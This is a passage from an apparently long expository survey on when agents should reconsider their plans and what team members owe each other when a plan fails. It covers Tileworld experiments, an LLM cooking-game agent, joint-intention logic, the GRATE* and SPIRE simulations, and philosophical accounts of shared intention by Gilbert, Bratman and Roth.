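The robots at the building site could use the rule to decide whether to rethink who fetches the fourth panel. Suppose the plan assigns it to B, but A has finished its work next to the store. The robots know their positions without any planning, so A being much closer to the store than B is enough reason to reconsider the assignment. Only then would they consider A's charge and other work, which also affect whether it should go.

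Cariani agrees that an agent doesn't need a separate test for whether to reconsider if it can deliberate with little effort, as a fast enough computer might. But he argues that many plans are too open-ended for that, such as when to change the subject of a conversation or how to finish a partly written script. His rule also overlooks improvements that take effort to discover. He accepts this because an agent that worked through complex matters just to decide whether to reconsider would lose the stability that plans provide.

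The rule probably reopens plans too easily in some cases. A single feature can trigger it, so a valuable hole on the far side of the grid will interrupt the agent as readily as one nearby. Cariani ran no simulations and leaves the thresholds to the designer, so the case for his rule rests on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how an agent's commitment to its plan affects its performance. They simplified Tileworld by removing the tiles, so an agent only had to reach a hole to score. The agent always knew where the holes were and planned a complete route to one hole at a time. Planning took time, and the world kept changing while the agent planned.

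Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how much of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering it. Cautious agents reconsidered after every step, bold agents only after finishing the plan, and others at points in between. They measured each agent's *effectiveness*, its score as a share of the points it could have earned.

According to Cariani's summary of the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering their plans. Cautious agents did best when it changed very fast, since a bold agent may then keep walking toward a hole that has disappeared.

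In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, where the agent had more to think about. It had to keep itself supplied with fuel and stockpile tiles, and it earned more points for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination.

More committed agents generally did better, but beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent did significantly better than the least committed one at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. Pollack attributes this to two opposing effects. In a slow world, filtering saves little because few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, filtering saves more time, but missing an opportunity also matters more because the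 agent can complete fewer of its tasks. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very poorly.

These experiments compare reconsideration policies only with each other, so they don't show how close any of them came to the best possible result. To find out, Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, described Tileworld as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Its solution is a *policy* that lists the best action for every possible state of the world. An agent with such a policy has no plan to reconsider, because it can look up its next action.

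The difficulty is the number of states. Each square of an *n* × *n* grid may or may not contain a hole, and the agent may be on any square, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million, and a 7 × 7 grid has about 10^16. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations, such as considering only the few closest holes. On a 7 × 7 grid, agents using these approximations did better than agents that committed to plans in the way Bratman and colleagues describe. On a 20 × 20 grid, the agents that committed to plans did better. An agent that commits to a plan can thus score lower in a small world, but commitment remains practical in worlds too large to solve in advance.

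### Letting the agent choose how committed to be

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose the right degree of boldness in advance. In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose as it went along. They adapted a method by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action the agent could take:

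value of deliberating = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time it takes

The agent deliberates if this value is positive and otherwise takes the next step of its plan.

Calculating the value exactly could take longer than deliberating, so Schut and Wooldridge used a shortcut for Tileworld. Let *D* be the distance to the hole the agent is heading for, *M* its average distance from all the squares on the grid, and *N* the estimated number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent carries on if

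*D* < *M* / *N*

and otherwise deliberates. The right-hand side works as a rough guess at how near the closest new hole might be. Suppose that *M* is 10 and the agent's hole is 4 steps away. With two new holes, *M*/*N* is 5 and the agent carries on. With three, it is about 3.3 and the agent reconsiders. The agent estimates *N* from the average rate at which holes appear, so a faster world makes it reconsider more often. Being close to its target makes it less likely to do so.

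Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with bold and cautious ones on a 20 × 20 grid. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one if the world changed slowly, but the cautious one did better once the world changed about 28 times per agent step. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate of change.

Slower planning hurt the cautious agent most. If making a plan takes as long as four steps, an agent that replans after every step spends four-fifths of its time planning. The adaptive agent's lead over the bold agent almost disappeared, though the adaptive agent took far fewer steps to earn a similar score, which would matter for a robot with a limited battery. The lead may have shrunk because the shortcut omits the penalty for planning that the general formula subtracts. The researchers also gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appeared and kept that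 rate constant, an advantage that real agents may lack.

Cariani objects that *M*/*N* ignores the new holes' point values and locations. He sees the rule as a simple check on the environment rather than a real estimate of what deliberation is worth. This description is fair, but Bratman and colleagues wanted a filter override to be a simple check, and in these tests the rule worked at least as well as a fixed policy.

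### Reconsidering when a teammate changes course

The Tileworld agents only had to deal with holes that appeared and disappeared. In a team, a plan can also go out of date because a teammate starts doing something else. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* presents BayesBeliefAgent, an agent that replans in response to this kind of change.

The researchers ran their tests in a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players share a kitchen, where they prepare ingredients, wash plates and deliver burritos. They can't send each other messages. A language model chooses each of BayesBeliefAgent's skills, such as cooking rice, and a simpler program carries it out. A skill can last up to 30 steps, long enough for the partner to begin the same job or abandon one that BayesBeliefAgent was relying on.

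The agent first has to work out what its partner is doing. It keeps a probability *b*(*s*) that the partner is carrying out skill *s*, and updates it from the partner's recent actions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ:

new *b*(*s*) = *η* × old *b*(*s*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*) × … × P(*a*ₖ | *s*)

Here P(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a player carrying out skill *s* would take action *a*, and *η* scales the results to add up to 1. The starting probabilities reflect how often the partner seems to have completed each skill so far, with one added to every count so that no skill starts at zero. The agent has no access to the partner's program, so it uses its own to estimate P(*a* | *s*) as the probability that it would take the same action while carrying out that skill.

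The agent then tests for a contradiction. It takes the skill it previously thought most likely and multiplies the probabilities of the partner's recent actions under that skill, going back at most ten steps. If the product is below 0.04, the partner's behavior contradicts the estimate. To avoid reacting to a single odd movement, BayesBeliefAgent interrupts its own skill only if four other conditions hold:

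- Its estimate has stayed the same for at least three updates.
- It gave that estimate a probability of at least 65 percent.
- It is in the middle of a skill.
- At least six steps have passed since it last interrupted itself.

Suppose the agent thinks its partner is cooking rice with probability 0.8 and washing plates with probability 0.2, and the partner's earlier actions fit cooking rice almost perfectly. Then the partner walks to the sink. The probability of this action is 0.03 for someone cooking rice and 0.6 for someone washing plates. Since 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.04, the agent detects a contradiction. It then multiplies each task's prior probability by the probability of the action, which gives 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 for cooking rice and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for washing plates. The updated probability of washing plates is therefore 0.12/0.144, or about 83 percent. The agent has to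 test for a contradiction before this update, because afterward washing plates would be its best estimate and a walk to the sink would no longer be surprising.

#### Fewer interruptions for a similar score

The partners were 12 programs trained to have different preferences about plating and washing, chopping and cooking, or fetching ingredients. The researchers compared the contradiction test with three other triggers, using the same language model with the same information for all four. The table shows the average score in two kitchens, Open and Ring, with the number of replans per game in parentheses.

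| Kitchen and partners' preferences | Contradiction test | Every ten steps | Partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43.0) | 1,510 (169.0) | 1,480 (119.0) |
| Open, chopping and cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15.0) | 304 (50.4) | 403 (34.0) |
| Open, fetching ingredients | 1,420 (3.0) | 1,395 (51.0) | 1,370 (115.0) | 1,400 (98.0) |
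| Ring, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (66.9) | 629 (107.1) | 721 (97.1) |
| Ring, chopping and cooking | 231 (7.5) | 218 (76.3) | 202 (87.5) | 201 (110.6) |
| Ring, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (52.8) | 455 (110.9) | 558 (103.3) |

In the first row, BayesBeliefAgent replanned twice per game and scored about the same as agents that replanned 43 to 169 times. In three of the six rows, another trigger scored higher, so the main benefit of the contradiction test is less replanning. The language-model judge is a poor filter in Bratman and colleagues' sense because deciding whether to replan requires running a language model.

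The researchers also measured what they call the *belief-action gap*. Among decisions where an agent had correctly identified its partner's skill, this is the fraction where it still chose or continued a skill that didn't complement it. They compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that doesn't interrupt a skill just because its partner changes course. In the Open kitchen, the two identified the partner's skill about equally well, with 79 and 78 percent accuracy, but the gap was 0.41 for ProAgent and 0.20 for BayesBeliefAgent. In Ring, the gap was 0.38 for ProAgent and 0.28 for BayesBeliefAgent.

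A further comparison suggests that the interruptions, which made the agent stop and think, accounted for much of the difference and helped more than the belief about what the partner was doing. When the researchers kept the belief in the language model's instructions but turned off the interruptions, the score in the first row fell from 1,533 to 1,190. When they kept the interruptions but removed the belief, it fell only to 1,405.

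#### Where it helped little or lost

In a third kitchen, Forced Coordination, the players depended closely on each other. No version in the trigger comparison averaged more than 19 points there, and the belief-action gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.42. The researchers attribute the weak results partly to the language model's planning, and replanning at the right moment doesn't help much if the new plan is poor.

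The evidence that interruptions raised the score is also limited. The researchers estimated the effect in seven settings and could rule out a zero effect with 95 percent confidence in only two, both in the Open kitchen. In Ring with the chopping and cooking partners, the agent averaged 33 points less with interruptions than without, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that interruptions narrowed the belief-action gap is stronger, with a clear reduction in five of the seven settings.

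At least one of GAMMA and TALENTS, two programs trained by reinforcement learning specifically for this game, outscored BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partners. BayesBeliefAgent needs no such training, but people must write its list of skills in advance. It used either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2 as its language model, and neither did consistently better.

The researchers also varied the threshold for a contradiction in the first row's setting. At 0.02, the agent replanned 0.8 times per game and its belief-action gap was 0.23. At 0.06, it replanned 5.6 times and the gap was 0.19. The gap was smallest, at 0.17, with the standard threshold of 0.04. Both more and less sensitivity made the agent worse, which resembles the choice Rosie's designer faced. The test covers only one setting, so the best threshold may be different elsewhere.

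### What changes when others rely on the plan

Schut and Wooldridge point out that researchers use the word "commitment" in two ways. For a single agent, it usually refers to the trade-off between deliberating and acting, while for several agents it means a pledge to follow a course of action. The Tileworld results concern only the trade-off. No other agent is waiting for a hole to be filled, so an agent that changes its mind bears all the consequences itself.

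Robot C, by contrast, has planned its hour around four panels. If B finds a slightly better use of its time, the improvement has to justify both B's thinking and the disruption to A and C. That disruption is a reason for teams to set a higher threshold for changing a plan than a lone agent would. It is a weaker reason to avoid reconsidering the plan, since B can reconsider and keep it without disturbing anyone.

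Agents in a team also have to consider when their teammates will rethink the plan. Under Schut and Wooldridge's rule, a robot close to its target carries on, while one farther away may reconsider. If each acts on its own conclusion, they may follow different plans. As Cariani argues, a fixed schedule for reconsidering gives a lone agent no information about whether its plan is still good. But it helps a team because everyone knows when the plan might change, and some robot fleets use one.

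The evaluations paired BayesBeliefAgent with partners that used fixed strategies. If both players used the contradiction test, each might change its plan in response to the other's change. For example, two cooks who were both preparing rice could both switch to washing plates. The six-step wait wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because both would wait equally long.

In a separate test, the researchers paired the agent with a copy of itself. The pair averaged 720 points in the Open kitchen and 637 in Ring, compared with 1,917 and 1,792 when the agent's partner was TALENTS. The scores don't show the cause of the gap. TALENTS may be better at the cooking task, and two copies of ProAgent scored even lower. But a rule that helps one team member adapt to a steady partner may not work as well when every member follows it.

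## What does a member owe the team when it finds that the plan cannot work?

When a team member finds that the plan can no longer succeed, the others will keep working until they find out too. Levesque and colleagues argued in 1990 that such a member may stop pursuing the goal but must try to make sure that the whole team knows. Computer scientists who built on this work wanted the duty to cover more kinds of failure. Philosophers disagree about whether the member may stop after telling the others or also needs their agreement.

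### What a convoy needs

In the two-car convoy described earlier, A leads B home until B knows the way. The drivers' matching intentions weren't enough to keep the convoy together, because either driver might privately conclude that the trip was over, or suspect that the other had done so.

Levesque and colleagues expect more of a real convoy. Driver A signals when it is time to start. The drivers keep each other in sight, and A does nothing that would make driver B's part impossible. B signals when he knows the way, and until then A assumes that B is still following. The drivers shouldn't have to agree on each of these points beforehand. Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of joint commitment that would imply this behavior, and they began with the commitment of a single agent.

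Their definitions use this notation, slightly simplified here:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| BEL(*x*, *p*) | *x* believes *p* |
| GOAL(*x*, *p*) | *x* has *p* as a goal |
| MB(*x*, *y*, *p*) | *x* and *y* mutually believe *p* |
| ◇*p* | *p* is true now or will be at some later time |
| □¬*p* | *p* is false and will never be true |
| UNTIL(*r*, *s*) | *s* stays true until *r* becomes true |

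A single agent *x* has a *persistent goal* *p*, held for a reason *q*, when

PGOAL(*x*, *p*, *q*) = BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, ¬*q*), GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*))

In words, *x* believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that the reason *q* no longer holds.

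### The definition that failed

The obvious way to extend this to a team is to replace belief with mutual belief throughout. The first attempt at a *joint persistent goal* was therefore

JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) = MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*p*) ∧ MG(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∧ UNTIL(MB(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*q*), MG(*x*, *y*, *p*))

Here MG(*x*, *y*, *p*) is a mutual goal, meaning that *x* and *y* mutually believe that they both want *p*. The two agents start with this goal and keep it until they mutually believe that they have achieved *p*, that *p* is impossible, or that the reason for the goal no longer holds.

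One private discovery is enough to break the definition:

1. A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, so he believes that leading B home is impossible.
2. A rational agent doesn't pursue what it believes to be impossible, so A drops the goal.
3. A knows what his own goals are, so he no longer believes that both drivers have this one. The mutual goal has ended.
4. B has learned nothing, so the drivers don't mutually believe that the goal is impossible. But under the definition, the mutual goal had to last until they did.

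So A and B never had a joint persistent goal, even while everything was going well. The definition works only for teams whose members can't discover things privately, and those teams would have little need for it.

### The weak goal

Levesque and colleagues solved the problem by weakening what each member may assume about the others. Member *x* has a *weak goal* *p* relative to *y* when one of three things is true:

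- ¬BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*): *x* doesn't believe that *p* is true yet and wants it to be.
- BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB(*x*, *y*, *p*)): *x* believes that *p* is true and wants this to become mutual belief.
- BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*)): *x* believes that *p* will never be true and wants this to become mutual belief.

The final definition is the same as the first attempt except in its last part:

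JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*, *q*) = MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*p*) ∧ MG(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∧ UNTIL(MB(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, ¬*q*), WMG(*x*, *y*, *p*))

WMG(*x*, *y*, *p*) means that *x* and *y* mutually believe that each has the weak goal. Both members still want *p* when the team begins. From then on, each can count on the other either to be pursuing *p* or to be trying to report its status. A's discovery no longer contradicts the definition, since he only moves from the first kind of weak goal to the last.

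Several theorems follow, including that a joint persistent goal gives each member a persistent goal of its own. As long as *x* believes neither that *p* is true nor that it is impossible, there can be no mutual belief in either, so *x* must still have the weak goal. Only the first kind of weak goal fits what *x* believes, so *x* still wants *p*. A member therefore can't quit just because it suspects that its partner has quit.

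The theorem about impossible goals is

JPG(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∧ … ⊃ UNTIL(MB(*x*, *y*, *p*) ∨ MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*), [BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∧ ¬MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*)] ⊃ PGOAL(*x*, MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*)))

The symbol ⊃ means "implies", and the dots stand for a condition that *x* won't change its mind about the impossibility. In words, if two agents have a joint persistent goal and one comes to believe that the goal is impossible, that agent has a persistent goal of making the impossibility mutually believed until it is. The proof uses the weak goal again. The agent has dropped *p*, but it must keep a weak goal until there is mutual belief, and the last kind of weak goal is the only one it can still have.

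When one member discovers that *p* is impossible, the joint commitment ends because that member no longer wants *p*. The member still has a duty to inform the others. A matching theorem applies when a member discovers that *p* has been achieved, so a driver in a convoy who recognizes the road home has to let the other driver know. Levesque and colleagues see the same requirement in contracts, which normally specify something concrete to deliver because the other party has to be able to see that the work has been done.

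The theorems also explain why the uninformed member should keep going. B should keep following A, who may already have given up, because B knows that A is committed to telling him if the trip becomes pointless. If each driver quit at the first suspicion that the other had given up, any unexpected turn would break up the convoy. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each make the safest choice for themselves both end up worse off.

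### What the definition leaves out

Levesque and colleagues assume that a team can always reach mutual belief. But if messages can get lost, no exchange of messages can guarantee mutual belief. This matters most when a whole team has to switch plans at once. The helicopter company whose scout crashed is a harder case, because a destroyed scout can't believe anything. A pilot that followed the definition literally would never finish informing the team.

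A footnote offers a partial solution through the reason *q*, which could be that a deadline hasn't yet passed. Once the deadline passes, the members may drop the commitment regardless of *p*. They still need mutual belief that the deadline has passed, but robots that agreed on a time in advance and have accurate clocks can get this without sending a message.

The duty to inform has no deadline of its own. A member that believes success is impossible must want the team to eventually believe it too, and robot B could satisfy that by telling robot C after the hour was over. The duty also begins only once a member believes that success is impossible. B expects to manage one more trip but probably not two, so it has no duty to report this yet. The theory also assumes that a member never changes its mind about an impossibility, so B has no way to withdraw its report if it later finds a spare battery.

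The most important gap for a team with a plan is that a shared goal doesn't specify how to reach it. When B's battery fails, the robots can't carry out the plan in which B fetches every panel, but they may still finish on time if A fetches the last one. A commitment to the goal alone doesn't require B to tell the others about the failure, because the goal is still possible.

Levesque and colleagues define a *joint intention* as a joint persistent goal to carry out a particular action while mutually believing throughout that the team is doing so. If the action is "B brings four panels and C assembles them", B must report that this is impossible. But that ends the joint intention, and nothing in the definition requires the robots to stay together as a team while they look for another way to finish.

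### Joint responsibility

Nicholas Jennings found the same gap while building software to manage an electricity network. His *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992) reports that an early version, called GRATE, cooperated well until something unexpected happened. Some agents then kept working toward a goal that a teammate knew was obsolete. Others dropped a task they had accepted when a more important one arrived, without telling the agent that had asked for it. That agent might then wait for results that nobody was producing.

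In Jennings's solution, *joint responsibility*, each member commits separately to the goal and to the plan. *Using joint responsibility to co-ordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments* (Jennings and Mamdani, 1999) lists the reasons for dropping each commitment.

- **Goal:** the team has already achieved it, the reason for it has gone, or the team can never achieve it.
- **Plan:** following it won't achieve the goal, a member can't carry out one of the steps, or a member hasn't carried out a step as agreed.

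The reasons for dropping the goal come from Levesque and colleagues. Jennings added the others because a team that loses its plan will usually want a new one for the same goal. When any of these reasons applies, a member suspends its own part of the work and checks whether it can fix the problem. It then tells all its teammates that it is no longer committed and why, and proposes a remedy if it has one. B would report that it can't make the fourth trip because of its battery, and might suggest that A go instead.

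Explaining why something failed is more useful than reporting only that it failed, because the reason affects what the others should do. If a step is late, they can reschedule. If the plan no longer leads to the goal, they need a new plan, and if the goal is unattainable, they can stop.

#### The GRATE* experiments

Jennings built joint responsibility into a new version, GRATE*, and tested it on a simulated fault in the electricity network. A monitoring agent watched the network for changes, a blackout agent worked out which area had lost power, and a diagnosis agent used that result to find the faulty equipment. The whole job took 68 simulation cycles.

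Jennings compared three kinds of team. The *responsible* team followed the rules above. The *selfish* team planned together in the same way, but an agent that found a problem stopped work without telling anyone. The agents in the *implicit* team made no joint plan, but they sent each other information they knew the others could use, such as the state of the network.

The table shows which problems an agent in the implicit team would tell the others about. An agent in the responsible team told the others about all five.

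| Problem | Example in the simulation | Agent that finds it | Does the implicit team hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal has lost its purpose | The fault was only temporary | Monitoring | Yes |
| The goal is unattainable | Too much data is missing for a diagnosis | Diagnosis | No |
| The plan no longer leads to the goal | The network has changed too much for the diagnosis to be valid | Monitoring | Yes |
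| A step is impossible | The monitoring agent loses its supply of data | Monitoring | No |
| A step is late | The blackout agent takes on a more urgent task | Blackout | No |

The implicit team did as well as the responsible one when the bad news was a fact about the network, because its agents already shared such facts. It did worse when the problem was inside one agent. For example, when the diagnosis agent gave up for lack of data, the monitoring agent would have kept watching the network forever while it waited for a diagnosis, so Jennings had to add a cutoff at 80 cycles. The robots have the same problem with B's battery, which only B can observe.

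Jennings measured *wasted effort*, the number of cycles an agent kept working on its part of a doomed plan after the problem arose. If the fault turned out to be temporary at cycle 10 and the diagnosis agent stopped at cycle 15, that agent had wasted 5 cycles. Even a responsible team wasted some effort, because the monitoring agent noticed changes only at the end of a seven-cycle check and its message took another cycle to arrive.

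Jennings then raised the chance of a problem from 0 to 100 percent, with 100 runs at each setting. Wasted effort rose most slowly in the responsible team. The implicit team did worse, and the selfish team did worst.

In a separate test, he gave the agents extra three-cycle tasks that could interrupt the joint work. An agent in the responsible team announced how long its step would be delayed, and teammates waiting on that step brought other work forward. In the implicit team, the waiting teammates sat idle, so the joint work took longer and used more of the agents' time.

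The comparison favors the responsible team in some ways. Wasted effort doesn't include the effort spent on coordination, and in the main test agents could reason about coordination without limit and messages took only one cycle. The selfish team's wasted effort is also unsurprising, since its agents are designed to say nothing. The implicit team is the better test, because its agents were willing to help but didn't realize that the others were unaware of their difficulties.

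Joint planning delayed the start of work. The responsible team started at cycle 19, while the first agent in the implicit team started at cycle 7. When each message took 15 cycles, the responsible team didn't start until cycle 131, for a job of 68 cycles. Limits on computation mattered less. The responsible team finished noticeably later than the implicit one only when each agent could apply fewer than five coordination rules per cycle.

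Jennings attributes the slow start to how the team planned: the leader agreed on the time of every step from scratch, with one agent after another. A team with a ready-made plan could avoid most of this delay and still require its members to report failures.

### SharedPlans

In Grosz and Kraus's *SharedPlans* account of collaborative plans, the duty to inform follows from a member's intention that the whole plan succeed, so it doesn't need a separate rule. In their example, Kate and Dan are cooking dinner together, and Kate intends that the whole dinner succeed, including Dan's lasagna. If she finds that the oven is broken, she has a reason to tell Dan because he needs the information to succeed.

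This reason to speak also applies to problems that don't make a goal impossible, such as the conflict over the pan. It doesn't apply when a message wouldn't help the dinner. If Kate burns the mushroom puffs and has time to make something else, Dan may not need to know. But if the recipe for their joint dessert fails, neither cook can replace it alone.

SharedPlans also addresses the gap between a goal and a way of reaching it, since the members must mutually believe in a recipe. The account is weakest when a member finds that the goal is impossible, which is the case Levesque and colleagues' account handles best. If Kate becomes certain that there can be no dinner, she can't rationally go on intending that it succeed, so that intention can't give her a reason to tell Dan. She might want to spare him an hour of useless work, but that is a separate motive. Levesque and colleagues designed the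 weak goal for this case.

### Does a member need permission to stop?

A GRATE* team member with good reason to stop only has to tell the others. If a more important task arrives, the blackout agent postpones its part of the diagnosis and then announces the new time, without asking whether the others object.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people who share an intention owe each other more than an announcement when one of them wants to stop. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) describes Queenie and Rom, who are walking to a nearby town to shop. Halfway there, Queenie stops and declares that she isn't going any further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded.

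Gilbert derives the *concurrence criterion* from cases like this. Unless the parties have some special understanding, they must all agree before anyone can change the shared intention, end it or release a member from it. Each party also owes the others its share of the action. When Queenie slows down, Rom can tell her to hurry, and she accepts his right to do so by apologizing.

Gilbert explains these facts by saying that Queenie and Rom are jointly committed to intend "as a body" to go shopping. They created the commitment together, so neither can cancel it alone, whereas either could drop a personal intention at will. Gilbert concludes that no combination of personal intentions, however complicated, can amount to a shared one.

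Gilbert's joint commitment is therefore stricter than the one Levesque and colleagues define. Their theory requires a member who drops the goal to tell the others, but hers requires him to get their agreement first. In another of her examples, Ned and Olive plan to hike to the top of a hill. Ned soon realizes the climb is too much for him and decides to go only halfway, but he puts off telling Olive. When they meet a friend, Olive says that they intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks Olive is right, because Ned's private decision hasn't changed what the two of them intend. In Levesque and colleagues' theory, the joint commitment ended as soon as Ned concluded that he couldn't do it, leaving only his duty to tell her.

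#### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Michael Bratman, whose work with Israel and Pollack on plans as filters came up earlier, builds shared intention entirely from the intentions of individuals. In the 1993 version that Gilbert summarizes, you and I share an intention to paint a house if three conditions hold:

1. Each of us intends that we paint it.
2. Each of us intends that we do so because of both our intentions, and through individual plans that fit together.
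3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

The plans don't have to be identical, but they can't conflict. If you are set on painting the house green and I am set on purple, we don't yet share an intention to paint it. Grosz and Kraus designed SharedPlans to have the features that a related account of Bratman's requires.

Under this account, a member who wants to stop can drop its own intention, which ends the shared intention. Doing so may still wrong the others, and Bratman explains why with a moral principle from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Roughly, if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, and they want that assurance, you have to do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. Shared intentions usually come with obligations of this kind, but Bratman denies that the obligations are part of what a shared intention is.

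In one of his examples, two singers enjoy performing duets, but each announces that she does not promise to continue and may change her mind. They seem to share an intention to sing without owing each other anything. Gilbert replies that they have made a side agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations. In the same way, Rom could agree before setting out that Queenie may stop whenever she likes.

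Gilbert and Bratman also disagree about agreements that nobody means to keep. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman considers Marta and José, who agree to walk to the bank although each secretly intends to stop on the way. Gilbert holds that they have a collective goal. Bratman says they don't share an intention, because their actual intentions will make the walk break down. He allows that they may still owe each other something and be open to criticism.

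Both points are useful for designing a team of agents. A robot needs to know its teammate's intentions to predict whether the teammate will bring the panel. It also needs to know what they agreed, so that it can tell whether it may rely on the panel, or complain if it doesn't come. If the teammate gives up without saying so, its intention changes but the agreement stays the same, and a program that stores only one of them will miss the difference.

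#### Roth's commitments between participants

Abraham Roth's position lies between Gilbert's and Bratman's. In *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, Roth (2004) discusses Jack and Sue, who are walking together when Jack gets too far ahead. A stranger could only comment on the walk, but Sue's complaint is part of how she and Jack carry it out. Roth calls what Jack owes Sue a *contralateral commitment*, a commitment from one participant to another.

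Like Gilbert, Roth thinks such commitments are part of acting together, and he doubts Scanlon's principle can explain them. People who know each other well often act together without wanting or giving assurance, so the principle wouldn't apply to them, but they can still complain if one of them walks too fast. Roth also thinks the principle makes it too hard to leave. A participant who trusts another's judgment may expect her to adjust the activity when circumstances change, without asking permission first.

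Roth therefore rejects Gilbert's requirement that everyone agree. A participant can sometimes withdraw or change the plan alone, and for weaker reasons than would justify breaking a promise. But a mere change of mind isn't enough, and the others can challenge the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a version in which the others must accept a change made in response to new circumstances unless they think it rests on a mistake. It also reports that many philosophers find Gilbert's ban on unilateral withdrawal too strong.

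Roth points out that permission can also be too little. Suppose two people are painting a house, and one insists on going to buy special brushes. The other thinks the brushes won't work and the store will be closed, but lets him go so that he will find out for himself. The first painter has permission, but their plans no longer fit together. A team that asks its members only whether they consent to a change could approve a plan that some of them expect to fail.

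#### What this means for robot B

Suppose B has delivered its third panel and wants to leave for the charger, but it has lost radio contact with C.

- Under Gilbert's account, B can't release itself from the plan without C's agreement, although it might have good enough reasons to leave anyway.
- Under Bratman's, B has to consider what it has led C to rely on.
- Under Roth's, B may be entitled to go, but C can object once it finds out.

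If B's battery is nearly flat, permission makes no difference to whether B can fetch the fourth panel, but it matters more in deciding what to do next. Under Gilbert's criterion, B could report that the old plan has failed but couldn't decide by itself that the team will settle for three panels. The rules of joint responsibility let B propose that remedy and leave the designer to choose how the team agrees on a new plan.

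Gilbert and Roth rely mainly on judgments about how people talk and react when someone lets them down. These judgments are good evidence of what people expect from each other, and people may expect the same from robots they work with. But they don't show which rule would help a team of robots finish on time. A rule that requires everyone's agreement protects C from being left waiting, but it can also keep B working on a hopeless task whenever the radio fails.

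The robots can avoid much of this trouble by settling the terms of withdrawal before they start. For example, they could agree that any robot may leave once its charge falls below 10 percent, as long as it broadcasts a message first. Gilbert would count this as agreement given in advance, and in Levesque and colleagues' definition it could be part of the reason *q*. The message would still help only if it reached C. Such a rule is easy to justify when a robot can't go on, but harder when it could finish its part and would rather do something more valuable.

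## When may a member leave its part of the plan for something better?

Suppose robot B's battery is fine and the plan is on course, but another building site offers B a job just as it should fetch the fourth panel. The job is worth 60 points more to B than the trip. If robot A is free, it can fetch the panel instead, and the team loses 30 points because of the delay. If A is busy, the panel stays in the store and the team loses 90 points. A is free 80 percent of the time.

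If we count both B's gain and the team's loss, B should leave when A is free (60 − 30 = 30) and stay when A is busy (60 − 90 = −30). This policy gains an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24 points per offer. Always leaving gains 18 and never leaving gains nothing, so a team that treats every promise as binding misses out on these points. But B gets its 60 points whether or not A is free, so it needs some reason to take A's availability into account. The duty to report an unachievable goal doesn't apply, because the team can still achieve its goal.

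Grosz and Hunsberger, in *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, argue that B may not make this decision alone. In their model, members may change their intentions about a group activity only in line with the group's decisions. Otherwise one cook might decide to make dinner tonight and the other tomorrow, and they would no longer be cooking together. A group could follow this rule and still give its members some freedom by deciding in advance on the penalty for leaving their part of the plan.

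### Penalties and reputation in SPIRE

Barbara Grosz, Sarit Kraus and their colleagues studied such costs with SPIRE, a simulation of self-interested agents that work as a team but keep their own incomes. They call the choice between a team commitment and a conflicting opportunity *intention reconciliation*. They based the simulation on a team that maintains computer systems, where a member might drop a routine backup to help restore a crashed machine.

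*The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) reports a simulation of 60 agents over 52 weeks, run in a system called SPIRE. Each week had 2,000 team tasks, each worth 5 to 100 points to whoever did it. SPIRE also made 600 outside offers a week, worth 100 to 195 points each, to randomly chosen agents. Each offer clashed with a team task, so an agent could accept it only by *defaulting* on that task.

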